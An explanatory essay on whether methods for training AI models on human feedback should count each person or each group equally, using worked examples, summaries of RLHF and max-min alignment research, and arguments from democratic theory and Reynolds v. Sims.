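# One person one vote or one group one vote when combining people's values for AI

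## What does it mean to count people, or to count groups?

AI developers train assistants such as chatbots partly on human judgments. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind of answer people tend to choose. But people disagree about which answers are good, often because their values differ, and a single model has to serve all of them. Training therefore has to combine their judgments by some rule, and that rule has to count something, such as people or groups.

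A method for combining people's values could give each person equal weight, in which case a community of eight million would count eighty times as much as a community of a hundred thousand. It could instead give each community equal weight, whatever its size. Political institutions do both. A referendum counts voters, while the United States Senate gives every state two seats. The choice matters whenever a large group and a small one want different things from the AI model.

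### From comparisons to a reward

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes three steps. First, the developer shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. The developer then fits a reward model, usually a neural network, which assigns a number to any answer. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example of the first step. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person comparing the answers chose the second.

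Nobody observes the reward itself, so the developer infers it from the choices. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

In the model, people are equally likely to choose either of two answers with equal rewards. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, people choose it about 73% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

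Some disagreements, such as one about who is president, mean that someone has made a mistake, but many do not. In a study of 15,000 people in five countries, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found substantially more variation in people's preferences than in the responses of 21 leading language models. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) treats such differences in preference data as expressions of human values rather than labelling errors.

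If that is right, fitting one reward model to everybody's choices involves a decision that nobody has examined. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*. Half the population gives options A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, every pair splits fifty-fifty, so the fitted model scores all three options equally, although B is the only one that leaves nobody with zero. If the two halves' rewards are kept separate, a rule that gives priority to the worse off selects B. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) distinguish two problems, predicting people's preferences about new answers and deciding how to combine them, and observe that RLHF research had concentrated almost exclusively on prediction.

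### The two rules

Suppose the prediction problem is solved, so that for every person we have a reward, a number saying how good a model's behaviour is by that person's standards. The *unit* is what the combining rule counts as one, either a person or a group. The *weight* of a unit is its fixed share in the result, set before anyone looks at how well off that unit is. To count groups, someone must first supply a *partition*, a division of the population in which each person belongs to exactly one group.

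The power mean is a convenient family of combining rules because one exponent, p, sets how much the badly off count. For rewards r_i and weights w_i that add up to 1, Cousins (2024), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, defines it as

M_p = (sum of w_i × r_i^p)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it becomes the lowest reward, so maximizing it is the max-min rule. A lower p gives more importance to gains for those with low rewards, which is called *inequality aversion*. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) derived this family from a short list of axioms. One of them, the Pigou–Dalton principle, requires that moving everyone closer to an unchanged average never make the result worse, which limits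 p to 1 or less.

Now let group g have n_g of the N people, so that its population share s_g is n_g / N. Let m_g be the power mean of its members' rewards, with the same exponent p and equal weights inside the group. The *person-level rule* is

W = (sum over groups of s_g × m_g^p)^(1/p)

and the *equal-group rule*, for G groups, puts 1/G where the population share stood:

W = (sum over groups of (1/G) × m_g^p)^(1/p)

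The person-level rule gives the same answer however the population is divided into groups. The term m_g^p is the average of r^p over the group's members. Multiplying it by n_g / N gives the members' total of r^p divided by N, and adding these up across groups gives the average of r^p over the whole population. This depends on using the same exponent within groups and between them. A developer who takes plain averages within groups and applies inequality aversion only across them is no longer using the person-level rule, even with population shares as weights, because badly off people in a well-off group no longer get any priority.

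Under the equal-group rule, the result depends on how people are divided into groups. At p = 1, the formula is the mean of the G group averages, and each group average is the mean of its n_g members' rewards. Each member's reward is therefore multiplied by 1/(G n_g), which gives people in smaller groups more weight, whereas the person-level rule multiplies every reward by 1/N.

### A worked example

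Group A has 80 people and group B has 20. A developer must choose between two versions of a model. Version X gives every member of A a reward of 0.8 and every member of B a reward of 0.3. Version Y gives A 0.6 and B 0.7.

| Rule | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-level, p = 1 | 0.70 | 0.62 | X |
| Equal-group, p = 1 | 0.55 | 0.65 | Y |
| Person-level, p = −1 | 0.600 | 0.618 | Y |
| Equal-group, p = −1 | 0.436 | 0.646 | Y |
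| Max-min | 0.30 | 0.60 | Y |

Going from X to Y lowers each A member's reward by 0.2 and raises each B member's by 0.4. If each person counts equally, X wins as long as A is more than twice the size of B, and here it is four times the size. Under the equal-group mean, group sizes do not affect the result. Each B member's reward is multiplied by 1/(2 × 20) = 0.025 and each A member's by 1/(2 × 80) = 0.00625, so one member of B counts as much as four members of A.

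In the row for p = −1, every person still has the same weight, but Y wins because inequality aversion has the same effect on the verdict as the group weights in the row above. (The person-level verdict changes from X to Y when p falls a little below −0.7.) Inequality aversion and group weights are not interchangeable, though, as the formula for a small gain shows. *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) derives how much a slight improvement for one unit adds to a weighted power mean: the unit's fixed weight, times its reward raised to the power p − 1, times a factor common to all units. For p below 1, the reward term grows as the reward falls.

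For the person-level rule with p = −1, this means that under version X a small gain for a B member counts about seven times as much as the same gain for an A member, since (0.8/0.3)² ≈ 7.1. Under version Y, B members are better off, and the ratio drops to (0.6/0.7)², or about 0.73, so a gain for an A member counts more. With the equal-group mean, the ratio is four under both versions.

Suppose a third version, Z, gives A 0.5 and B 0.9. The equal-group mean ranks Z above Y, at 0.70 against 0.65, even though moving from Y to Z lowers rewards for the worse-off majority and raises them for a minority that was already ahead. The person-level rule with p = −1 ranks Z well below Y, at 0.549 against 0.618. The rules differ because group weights help small groups, whereas inequality aversion helps people with low rewards. They agree about X and Y only because the small group was the worse-off one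 in X.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, use a formula that counts persons and has two separate settings. One raises the fixed weight of a designated subgroup, and the other, an exponent, gives priority to whoever the training data currently represent badly. They point out that a group that matters for a given application may already be well represented, while a badly represented person may be outside it. They also prove that when a single allocation is best for the worst-off person, a sufficiently low exponent selects it with or without the extra weights. Likewise, no set of positive weights can change 0.30 against 0.60 in the max-min row. The choice between counting people and counting groups still matters under max-min if someone first reduces each group to a plain average, because a group that averages 0.6 can contain a person at 0.1, whom a max-min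 rule over group averages will miss.

The equal-group result also depends on how people are divided into groups. If A is split into two groups of 40 with the same rewards as before, X and Y have the same equal-group mean, 0.633. If A is split into three groups, X wins. The person-level figures don't change in either case, because each person's rewards stay the same.

In the table's two rows at p = −1, the choice may depend on where the reward scale has its zero. Comparisons reveal only differences between rewards, as Liu and colleagues stress, so adding the same constant to every reward fits the data equally well. Such a shift doesn't change the choice at p = 1 or under max-min, but it may at the exponents in between. Adding 1 to every reward in the example makes the person-level rule with p = −1 switch back to X, by 1.67 to 1.62. A developer who wants inequality aversion short of max-min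 therefore needs a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone don't provide.

Even at p = 1, the rule adds up different people's numbers as if they were on the same scale. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) explicitly make this simplifying assumption in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. The assumption is substantial because, under the Bradley–Terry model, a large gap between two rewards means that a person consistently chooses one option over the other, which they can do without caring much. The example assumes a common scale from 0 to 1.

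### Equal between whom?

Both rules can claim to treat everyone equally, and the requirement of *anonymity* makes that claim precise. A rule is anonymous if its result stays the same when the units it counts, whether people or groups, swap rewards. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) states this condition for individuals, requiring that the result stay the same however they are relabelled.

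If the two groups in version X swap rewards, so that A gets 0.3 and B gets 0.8, the equal-group mean stays at 0.55 but the person-level mean falls from 0.70 to 0.40. If instead just one member of A swaps rewards with one member of B, the person-level mean stays at 0.70 and the equal-group mean rises from 0.550 to 0.559, because the 0.8 has moved to a member of the smaller group, whose reward gets more weight. The person-level rule is therefore anonymous between persons and the equal-group rule is anonymous between groups, but when groups differ in size, no rule of either form with finite p can be anonymous in both ways.

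### A group's average and a group's majority

The formulas above give each group a mean, which every member's reward affects, whereas "one group one vote" suggests that the group casts a vote. Political bodies often use a cruder method than the mean. *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021) describes the standard set-up, using the member states of the European Union as an example. Each group's representative votes yes if a majority within the group is in favour, and the weight of that vote is decided separately.

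Three groups of three people vote on a proposal. The first two groups each vote 2–1 in favour, and the third votes 3–0 against. If each group gets one vote, the proposal passes 2–1, although only four of the nine people support it.

The reversal comes entirely from the majority vote within each group, which treats each 2–1 split as unanimous support and so ignores the two dissenters. The equal group weights don't cause it, because the groups are all the same size and weighting them by population would give the same result. If each group had reported its average support (two thirds, two thirds and zero), the overall mean would have been 4/9 and the proposal would have failed, as it does when people are counted individually.

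Larger groups make larger reversals possible. With three groups of 27, *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (2021) calculates that 28 voters can decide the outcome, 14 in each of two groups, barely more than a third of the 81. How often the two counts clash depends on how opinions are distributed. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) reports that the probability of a clash is one in eight for three large districts of equal size, if every possible vote count in each district is equally likely. Real electorates don't fit that assumption, but the clash does occur. *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016) cites the American presidential election of 2000, when George W. Bush won the Electoral College against the popular majority. That case combines the effect of grouping with another, since the Electoral College also gives small states more electors per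 head.

A developer who records only each group's most popular answer for AI training loses the answers of the minority within each group, and no later choice of weights can recover them.

### Four separate choices

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists population weighting, equal weighting and max-min among the rules that encode different normative priorities. The list does not separate four choices that a developer can make independently: whom to ask, what unit to count, how much weight to give each unit, and how averse to be to inequality.

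The choice of whom to ask is the one most easily mistaken for one of the others. Suppose a developer recruits 50 people from A and 50 from B, perhaps to get a reliable picture of the smaller group, and then averages all 100 answers without adjustment. The result for version X is 0.55, the equal-group figure, though nobody decided that groups should count equally. Multiplying each A answer by 1.6 and each B answer by 0.4 restores the population shares and gives 0.70 again. A developer can therefore recruit extra people from a small group and still count persons, as long as the answers are reweighted this way. Conitzer and colleagues say that when asking everybody is infeasible, the aim is to choose a subset whose feedback leads to roughly the same model as feedback from all affected people would.

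A developer can also fix the weights so that the number of responses has no influence. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate several viewpoints for each demographic group. It averages within each group before weighting the groups, so that generating more viewpoints for one group does not give it more influence. It compares three weighting schemes: population shares, equal weights, and an inverse scheme that gives smaller groups larger weights. In the 80/20 example, the inverse scheme would give B 0.8 of the total weight and A 0.2, so one member of B would weigh as much as sixteen members of A. Equal weights for groups are therefore one point on a scale, and someone who thinks small groups deserve extra weight still has to explain why the right amount is the amount that makes groups equal.

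A voting system can also count groups while giving larger groups more weight. For example, each member of a council might follow their own group's majority and have votes in proportion to the group's population. Much of the research on two-tier voting is about choosing council weights that bring decisions as close as possible to those of a referendum of the whole population, which makes the groups a means of counting people.

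Inequality aversion can be set high or low when each person is a unit with equal weight. Bakker and colleagues did this with small discussion groups, ranking draft consensus statements under welfare functions that ranged from the plain average to max-min. They detected no reliable differences between the functions in people's average or minimum agreement. Changing the level of inequality aversion can change the outcome only when the options differ enough in whom they favour.

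## What do AI training methods count now?

Standard RLHF counts comparisons. To fit the reward model, the developer adds up its prediction errors over all recorded choices, giving each choice the same weight no matter who made it. Someone who labels 1,000 pairs therefore influences the result as much as a hundred people who label ten pairs each, and a group's weight is its share of the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common shortcut that trains the assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model, weights people the same way because its training objective is also an average over comparisons.

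Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, put this into a formula. Let η_u be the share of comparisons that come from group u, and P_u the probability that a comparison from that group favours answer 1 over answer 2. With enough data and a flexible enough model, pooled training arrives at

P(1 over 2) = sum over groups of η_u × P_u

Inside each group, P_u is an average over the members, again weighted by how much data each of them supplies.

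Suppose group A has 80 people, who choose answer 1 90% of the time, and group B has 20 people, who choose it 10% of the time. If everybody labels the same number of pairs, the pooled probability of choosing answer 1 is 0.74, and the fitted model scores answer 1 about 1.05 higher than the alternative. If each member of B labels four times as many pairs as each member of A, each group supplies half of the data, the pooled probability is 0.5, and the model scores the two answers equally. The groups now have equal weight only because B's members each labelled more pairs.

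Collecting the same number of comparisons from everyone still doesn't reproduce the person-level rule exactly. Pooling averages people's choice probabilities, and a probability can't rise above 1 however large the difference in rewards. Suppose the 80 members of A choose answer 1 65% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.62, while the 20 members of B choose answer 2 99% of the time, a difference of 4.6 the other way. The pooled probability of choosing answer 1 is 0.522, so the fitted model ranks it first. The person-level rule averages the hundred people's own rewards, which puts answer 2 ahead by 0.42. It isn't obvious which ranking is better.

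Real datasets mix several ways of counting. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, rate answers from 21 language models. For the United Kingdom and the United States, they recruited samples of at least 300 people matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, which in effect counts people. Elsewhere they set quotas so that each region of the world had similar numbers, which is closer to counting groups. They acknowledge that the two national samples tilt the dataset towards two Western countries. They also asked each participant for six conversations, which evens out how much each person contributes, but let participants decide how long to continue. A two-turn conversation produces up to six ratings, and a ten-turn conversation produces up to 22.

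A developer who pools all of PRISM uses this mixture as the weights. The weights would also vary by subject, because participants picked their own topics and Kirk and colleagues found some significant links between people's identities and the topics they raised. A developer can correct this by reweighting the ratings by person or by group, because every rating has a pseudonymous identifier that links it to the participant's profile. Kirk and colleagues built the dataset partly to study how sampling decisions affect welfare. Pooled comparisons that lack such identifiers can't be reweighted by person or by group.

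### What pooling costs a minority

In 2024, when few researchers had worked on conflicting preferences in RLHF, Chakraborty and colleagues tried to prove that a pooled reward fails small groups. They define a group's *alignment gap* as the reward it loses, by its own standards, because the developer optimized the model for the pooled reward instead of for that group. Their main theorem gives a lower limit:

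gap ≥ c × ε × (1 − η_u)

Here c combines the constants of the training set-up, and ε measures how much the group's preferences differ from other groups'. As the group's share of the data approaches zero, the last factor rises towards 1, which raises the guaranteed minimum loss.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it doesn't determine which weights a developer should use. With only two groups, ε is the same for both, and since their shares add up to 1, the lower limits on their losses always add up to c × ε. Under pooling, the limit for a group with 20% of the data is four times that for a group with 80%. If each group supplied half of the data, the limits would be equal and their sum unchanged. The theorem shows that disagreement makes some loss unavoidable and that pooling puts more of it on the smaller group. Whether that division is unfair is a separate question,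 which depends on whether 80 people should bear the same loss as 20.

Their experiment shows how quickly a minority can lose out. GPT-4 stood in for the annotators, following written instructions that gave two groups different preferences, so no actual group took part. The researchers fitted a single reward model to datasets in which one group had more and more users, then tested how often the model ranked a pair of answers as each group's members would. The last column below reweights their reported accuracies by the ratio of users.

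| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average over groups | Average over people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Most of the minority's loss occurs between 1:1 and 2:1. From 2:1 onward, the model does worse for the minority than a coin toss would, because it has learned the majority's preferences and the minority often wants the opposite.

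Chakraborty and colleagues report the average over groups as "total" accuracy, and by that measure the model gets steadily worse. If each person counts equally instead, accuracy at 10:1 is no lower than at 1:1. Combining groups into one test score therefore requires the same choice as training does, between counting people and counting groups. A researcher who reports only the group average has decided that a group a tenth as large matters just as much.

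### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, uses a separate reward model for each group. At each training step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the assistant in that group's favour, with the usual penalty for straying too far from the starting model. If the groups aren't labelled, the algorithm infers them from the data by assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refitting each model to the people assigned to it, and repeating.

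The researchers had GPT-4 compare each trained model's answers with those of the untrained base model, Tulu 2 with 7 billion parameters. On the first pair of simulated groups, the max-min model won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60.0% by the minority's. The pooled model trained at 10:1 won 55.1% and 45.1%. Even the pooled model trained on equal numbers did worse than max-min, at 56.0% and 52.0%. On the other two pairs of groups, max-min beat the 10:1 model by about 10 percentage points by the minority's standards. The test used only 50 prompts, so each prompt accounts for about two percentage points. The minority's improvement is hard to attribute to chance alone, but the majority's small one could easily be noise.

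The majority lost almost nothing, probably because of the particular preferences in the simulation. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated users wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, and the max-min model wrote reviews that were both. Some preferences can't be satisfied together, such as when one group wants a model to discuss a subject and another wants it to refuse. Max-min then makes the majority worse off, and would do so even for a very small gain to a very small group.

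Chakraborty and colleagues take their objective from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. They describe it as maximizing "the minimum utility of all individuals", but their formula takes the minimum over subpopulations, and they don't defend the change. A minimum over groups can miss a badly off person inside one of them. The algorithm fits each group's reward model to its members' pooled comparisons, so the person it misses may simply have labelled very little.

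The developer also has to choose the number of groups in advance, and this number determines what the method counts. MaxMin-RLHF is the same as ordinary RLHF if there is only one group, and the same as the rule about individuals that the paper cites if there are as many groups as people. With any number in between, the method protects people to the extent that they resemble others in their group.

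*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adapts DPO and applies max-min to prediction error instead, so the worst-off group is the one whose choices the model predicts worst. After each training example, the algorithm raises the weight of that example's group according to the size of the error, so groups with large accumulated errors gradually dominate training. It also corrects for how much data each group has, so a group doesn't fall behind merely because it is small.

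They compared this with ordinary pooling and with a scheme that applies the equal-group rule to prediction error by weighting each comparison inversely to the size of its group's dataset. In simulations with two groups that differed in size but not in how they responded, equal group weights achieved most of what the max-min method did. When the groups had equal amounts of data but different response patterns, equal weights were identical to pooling and didn't help, while the max-min method still lowered the worst group's error. Fixed weights based on size can't correct for this because a group can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to its size.

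Ramesh and colleagues also used real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan to train Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Japan supplied 712 items and India 376, so pooling the answers would have given Japan nearly twice India's weight, although India has more than ten times as many people. The max-min method improved accuracy for the worst-predicted country and narrowed the accuracy gaps between countries. The two countries it favoured had already been the worst predicted before this stage of training. If Ramesh and colleagues number the countries in the order they list them, one of the two was Japan, which had the most data.

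We can learn little from this experiment about how to settle a disagreement, because the prompt includes the user's group. The model can give a Nigerian and a Japanese user different answers, so the countries compete for training effort rather than for control of a shared answer. The researchers also kept only each country's most popular answer, which discards the minority answers within it. Prediction error also doesn't measure welfare. A group may be hard to predict because its members answer inconsistently, in which case giving it extra weight could make the model worse for other groups without making it much better for anyone. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a setting that trades worst-group performance against average performance, but don't settle how to choose it.

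### When a party can be a person or a group

In their work on multi-party RLHF, first circulated in March 2024 and since heavily revised, Zhong and colleagues write their formulas in terms of parties rather than groups. The revised version defines a *party* as any lasting source of preferences, either an individual or a stakeholder group with several people labelling on its behalf. The method estimates each party's reward separately, then picks the model that scores highest on the average, the geometric mean or the minimum of the parties' rewards.

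Every party gets the same weight. If the two parties are a trade union with 10,000 members and a single employer, each gets half of the total weight. Zhong and colleagues call equal weighting "a modeling and normative choice" and say that other weights are possible, but don't analyse them. The method also takes the list of parties as given. Their formulas therefore amount to the person-level rule if every party is a person and the equal-group rule if every party is a group. A developer who includes both people and groups as parties would need to defend the resulting rule separately.

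One of their theorems may explain why researchers so often treat groups as the parties. It guarantees how accurately the method learns a party's reward, but only if each party supplies many more comparisons than the reward model has features. In a language model, those features may be the internal representation of a prompt and answer, which is usually thousands of numbers. PRISM participants rated about 46 answers each, so the guarantee doesn't apply to data like this if every person is a party, whereas a group of several hundred people could together supply enough comparisons. Sharing information between parties reduces the error but doesn't remove the condition. Researchers therefore have a statistical reason to estimate preferences by group, which can easily lead them to give groups equal weight. But a developer could estimate rewards by group and then weight each group by its population.

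Bakker and colleagues show that a system can count individuals without a long record for each person. They recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, sorted them into 746 small discussion groups, and asked everybody to write a short opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A single reward model takes one person's opinion and a draft consensus statement, and predicts how far that person would agree. The written opinion replaces the many comparisons that Zhong and colleagues need. The system generates 16 drafts, predicts every member's agreement with each, and selects one, weighting all members equally.

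Bakker and colleagues' system first predicts what each person will prefer and then combines those predictions to choose a statement. Only the second step has to count people equally. To train the reward model, the researchers turned each person's six ratings into pairs and dropped the ties. A participant who gave six different scores contributed up to 15 pairs, while one who gave the same score throughout contributed none. This may make the model's predictions better for some people than for others, but it doesn't give anyone extra votes when the system chooses a statement. When the researchers secretly left out some members' opinions, those members were more likely to dissent from the resulting statement, which is some evidence that individual contributions mattered.

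The method suits a few people who have all written about the question. An assistant with millions of users can't ask each of them for a paragraph before it answers, so a developer who wants to count individuals at that scale has to predict agreement from much less information about each person.

### Weights for buying feedback

Human labels cost money, so many developers have an AI model predict what a person would choose. Ding and colleagues study whose predicted labels to replace with real ones when the budget is limited. In their formula, a person's utility is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels representing that person's preferences, and purchased labels are treated as exact. The algorithm buys labels one at a time, each time choosing the one with the largest estimated gain in total welfare. The formula gives a designated target group extra weight, γ, and everyone else a weight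 of 1.

The experiments used synthetic characters, with a random tenth of them as the target group and a budget that covered 20% of all comparisons. Without inequality aversion, raising γ from 1 to 2 sent more than a third of the comparisons collected to the target group. The group's average utility rose by 9 to 10 percentage points, while the averages for the whole population and for the worst-served tenth fell. At γ = 2 the target group holds 18% of the total weight, and it would need γ = 9 to match the combined weight of everyone else. A weight far below group equality can therefore redirect a large part of a budget.

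Strong inequality aversion reduced these side effects. With γ = 2 and an exponent of −5, the target group was still about 4 points better off than with no special treatment, while the population average was only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. As the target group's labels improved, further purchases for it counted for less, so the algorithm shifted its purchases to other people.

The effect on the finished model was much smaller. Ding and colleagues trained models under four combinations of γ and exponent on two of the datasets, and tested how well they predicted the choices of people from the training data. No measure varied by more than 0.13 points across the four combinations, while using their algorithm instead of buying labels at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points. At least in this setting, how carefully a developer chose the labels mattered more than whose preferences got more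 weight. The moral argument over weights could still matter a great deal where preferences conflict more sharply, but a change in the weights does not necessarily carry through to the model in full.

One of Ding and colleagues' theorems gives a reason to weight groups that doesn't rely on group equality. Suppose the population divides into separate groups, each group has a minimum acceptable average utility, and the budget can be spent in a way that meets every minimum. Maximizing the unweighted average utility may still leave a group below its minimum. They prove that there are always weights, the same for everyone within a group, under which at least one of the best allocations meets every minimum. These weights depend on the minimums and on how much of the budget it takes to help each group. They might make the groups equal, but there is no reason to expect that.

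### Why better prediction doesn't make equal weights fair

Wu and colleagues make the most direct comparison of group weights. They try to predict how a country's population will answer a survey question. For each question, a language model selects relevant attributes from a fixed list, always including age and gender, and the system forms groups from their combinations. It then uses the simulated viewpoints to produce one forecast per group and combines these forecasts under each of the three weighting schemes.

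Wu and colleagues tested this on 28,763 country-question pairs from 131 countries. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual answers, where zero is a perfect match.

| Language model | Population shares | Equal weights | Inverse weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.2884 | 0.2869 | 0.2870 |
| Phi-3.5 | 0.2749 | 0.2669 | 0.2670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.2750 | 0.2681 | 0.2682 |
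| Qwen3-14B | 0.2835 | 0.2757 | 0.2758 |

Equal weights do best in every row, but by at most 0.008. The choice of weights explains little of the method's success, since the method beats its main rival by 0.04 to 0.08 even with population shares. The last two columns are almost identical because Wu and colleagues compute inverse weights by subtracting each group's population share from 1 and rescaling, which makes the weights nearly equal when there are many groups. With about 32 groups per question, roughly the average here, a group with 10% of the population gets 2.9% of the weight and a group with 1% gets 3.2%.

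This table is not good evidence for giving groups equal weight, because the prediction target is the distribution of answers in the whole population, where each group counts in proportion to its size. If the group forecasts and the population shares were both exact, weighting by population would reproduce that target perfectly, and equal weights would generally miss it. Equal weights can predict better only because the forecasts or the shares contain errors.

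Wu and colleagues find that larger groups tend to have less accurate forecasts, so population weights give the most influence to the worst estimates. Suppose 60% of group A and 20% of group B support a policy, and A is 80% of the population, so true support is 52%. If the model wrongly puts A's support at 90% and gets B right, population weights produce 76% and equal weights 55%. Equal weights come closer because they give less influence to the bad estimate of A's support. If the model gets both groups right, population weights produce the true 52%, while equal weights produce 40%.

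The population shares are approximate too, because Wu and colleagues multiply the separate shares for age, gender, religion and so on as if these traits were unrelated. This approximation may also favour equal weights. They warn that equal weighting "is not a universal fairness rule".

An accurate national total also does not show that the model represents each group well. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives a counterexample with two equally large groups. In one, 80% of people choose option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two groups' answers predicts the national figure of 50% exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Wu and colleagues checked their forecasts against survey records for individual groups, using Qwen2.5-7B and equal weights. The average distance between forecast and record was 0.267 for groups and 0.211 for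 countries, which suggests that some errors about groups cancel in national totals.

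## Why should each person count equally?

Predictive accuracy can't show which weights are fair, so the choice between persons and groups needs a moral argument. The usual argument for counting persons starts from *normative individualism*, the view that only the interests of individual persons matter in themselves. When a developer changes how an assistant answers medical questions, particular people get better or worse advice. The change may also help or harm a nation or religious community, but on this view that matters only because of how it affects their members.

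Normative individualism allows a group to have weight as long as that weight can be traced back to the interests of persons. It doesn't assume that people are selfish or isolated. Someone may care more about the survival of her language than about her own comfort, and that concern counts among her interests. An individualist can also use groups as a device, for example by using council votes to approximate a referendum.

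Counting only persons doesn't yet make their weights equal, because a rule could still count some of them twice. Under the equal-group rule, a member of the larger group in the 80/20 example has a quarter of the weight of a member of the smaller one, and whoever imposes that rule owes her a reason she could accept. Her loss is no smaller because many other people resemble her. She might accept having less weight because the other person is worse off or has more to lose from the decision, since she would want the same consideration in that position. But neither reason follows from group size, because a member of a small group can be well off and barely affected.

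The argument implies that people who favor unequal weights must justify them, but it doesn't show that they can't. Defenders of group weights point to inequality between groups, minorities that lose vote after vote, and interests that members have only as a group.

### When one person changes groups

The equal-group rule can also give a different result when nobody's reward changes. Suppose group A has six people, group B has four, and a developer must choose between versions X and Y of a model. Each person in A gets a reward of 0.7 from X and 0.5 from Y, and each person in B gets 0.4 from X and 0.65 from Y. One person in A then moves to B, perhaps because she converts to another religion or because a statistical office redraws its categories. Everyone's rewards stay the same.

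| Rule at p = 1 | X | Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-group, before the move | 0.550 | 0.575 | Y |
| Equal-group, after the move | 0.580 | 0.560 | X |
| Person-level, before and after | 0.580 | 0.560 | X |

Her move changes the weight of all ten people. She and the five she leaves behind each rise from one twelfth of the total weight to one tenth, while the four she joins each drop from one eighth to one tenth. Nobody has learned anything new about what these people want or how much it matters to them. The move also gets her the version she prefers, so if the developer relies on people to report their own group, she has a reason to misreport hers.

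Her move can't change the result of a rule that is anonymous between persons and takes only their rewards as input. But using this as an argument against group weights assumes the conclusion. The equal-group rule is anonymous between groups, and someone who thinks groups are the right units will say this is the anonymity that matters.

Conitzer and colleagues treat the question as open for AI. They point out that anonymity rules out weighted voting, but a developer might want to give more weight to experienced evaluators, or less to people who influence one another's answers. They also note that the "voters" in social choice theory don't have to be human and could be ethical principles, each ranking a model's answers. Anonymity can apply to people, countries or principles, so someone has to decide on other grounds which of them to treat as interchangeable.

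### From Bentham's dictum to equal districts

Democratic theory offers reasons to give votes to persons rather than groups. In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill credits Jeremy Bentham with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". According to *Utilitarianism, Rights and Equality* (2009), commentators usually read this as a reminder to include everyone's interests in the calculation, not as a grant of rights. On that reading, the dictum supports weighting everyone's interests equally but doesn't protect anyone from a heavy loss when others gain more.

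Giving people's interests equal weight is also different from giving people equal votes. Mill proposed extra votes for educated people because he thought they understood the issues better and judged more impartially. Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), reject the proposal because knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to represent other people's interests, or any inclination to advance them. They make an exception for cases where everyone has the same interests and people differ only in what they know. By the same distinction, expertise is a good reason to give the experienced evaluators extra weight when the disagreement is about who is president of South Africa, but a poor one when it is about how a model should discuss religion.

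*Equality of power and fair public decision making* reports that political theorists widely regard giving each person's opinion equal weight as the defining feature of democracy. The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends equal weight in *The Rule of the Many*. In Brighouse and Fleurbaey's summary, he argues that people have interests in matters that are unavoidably collective, and that considering those interests equally requires giving people equal power over the outcome. A model that has to serve everyone is one such collective matter. Others, including Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves and Charles Beitz in *Political Equality* (1989), think that fair shares of power depend on a wider theory of justice. In their view, the case for equal votes needs support from an account of people's interests.

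In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on something very close to the equal-group rule. According to the National Constitution Center's summary of the case, Alabama had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1900, and some state constitutions gave every county one representative or senator regardless of population. The Court required states to base both houses of their legislatures on population, as nearly as practicable. "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres," wrote Chief Justice Earl Warren. He argued that giving some citizens' votes more weight has the same effect as letting them vote two, five or ten times while others vote once, which a state could hardly allow. He described the rights at stake as "individual and personal in nature".

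The Court said the United States Senate, with two seats per state, wasn't a precedent for counties because it came out of a compromise among sovereign states. That history doesn't show whether the Senate treats voters fairly.

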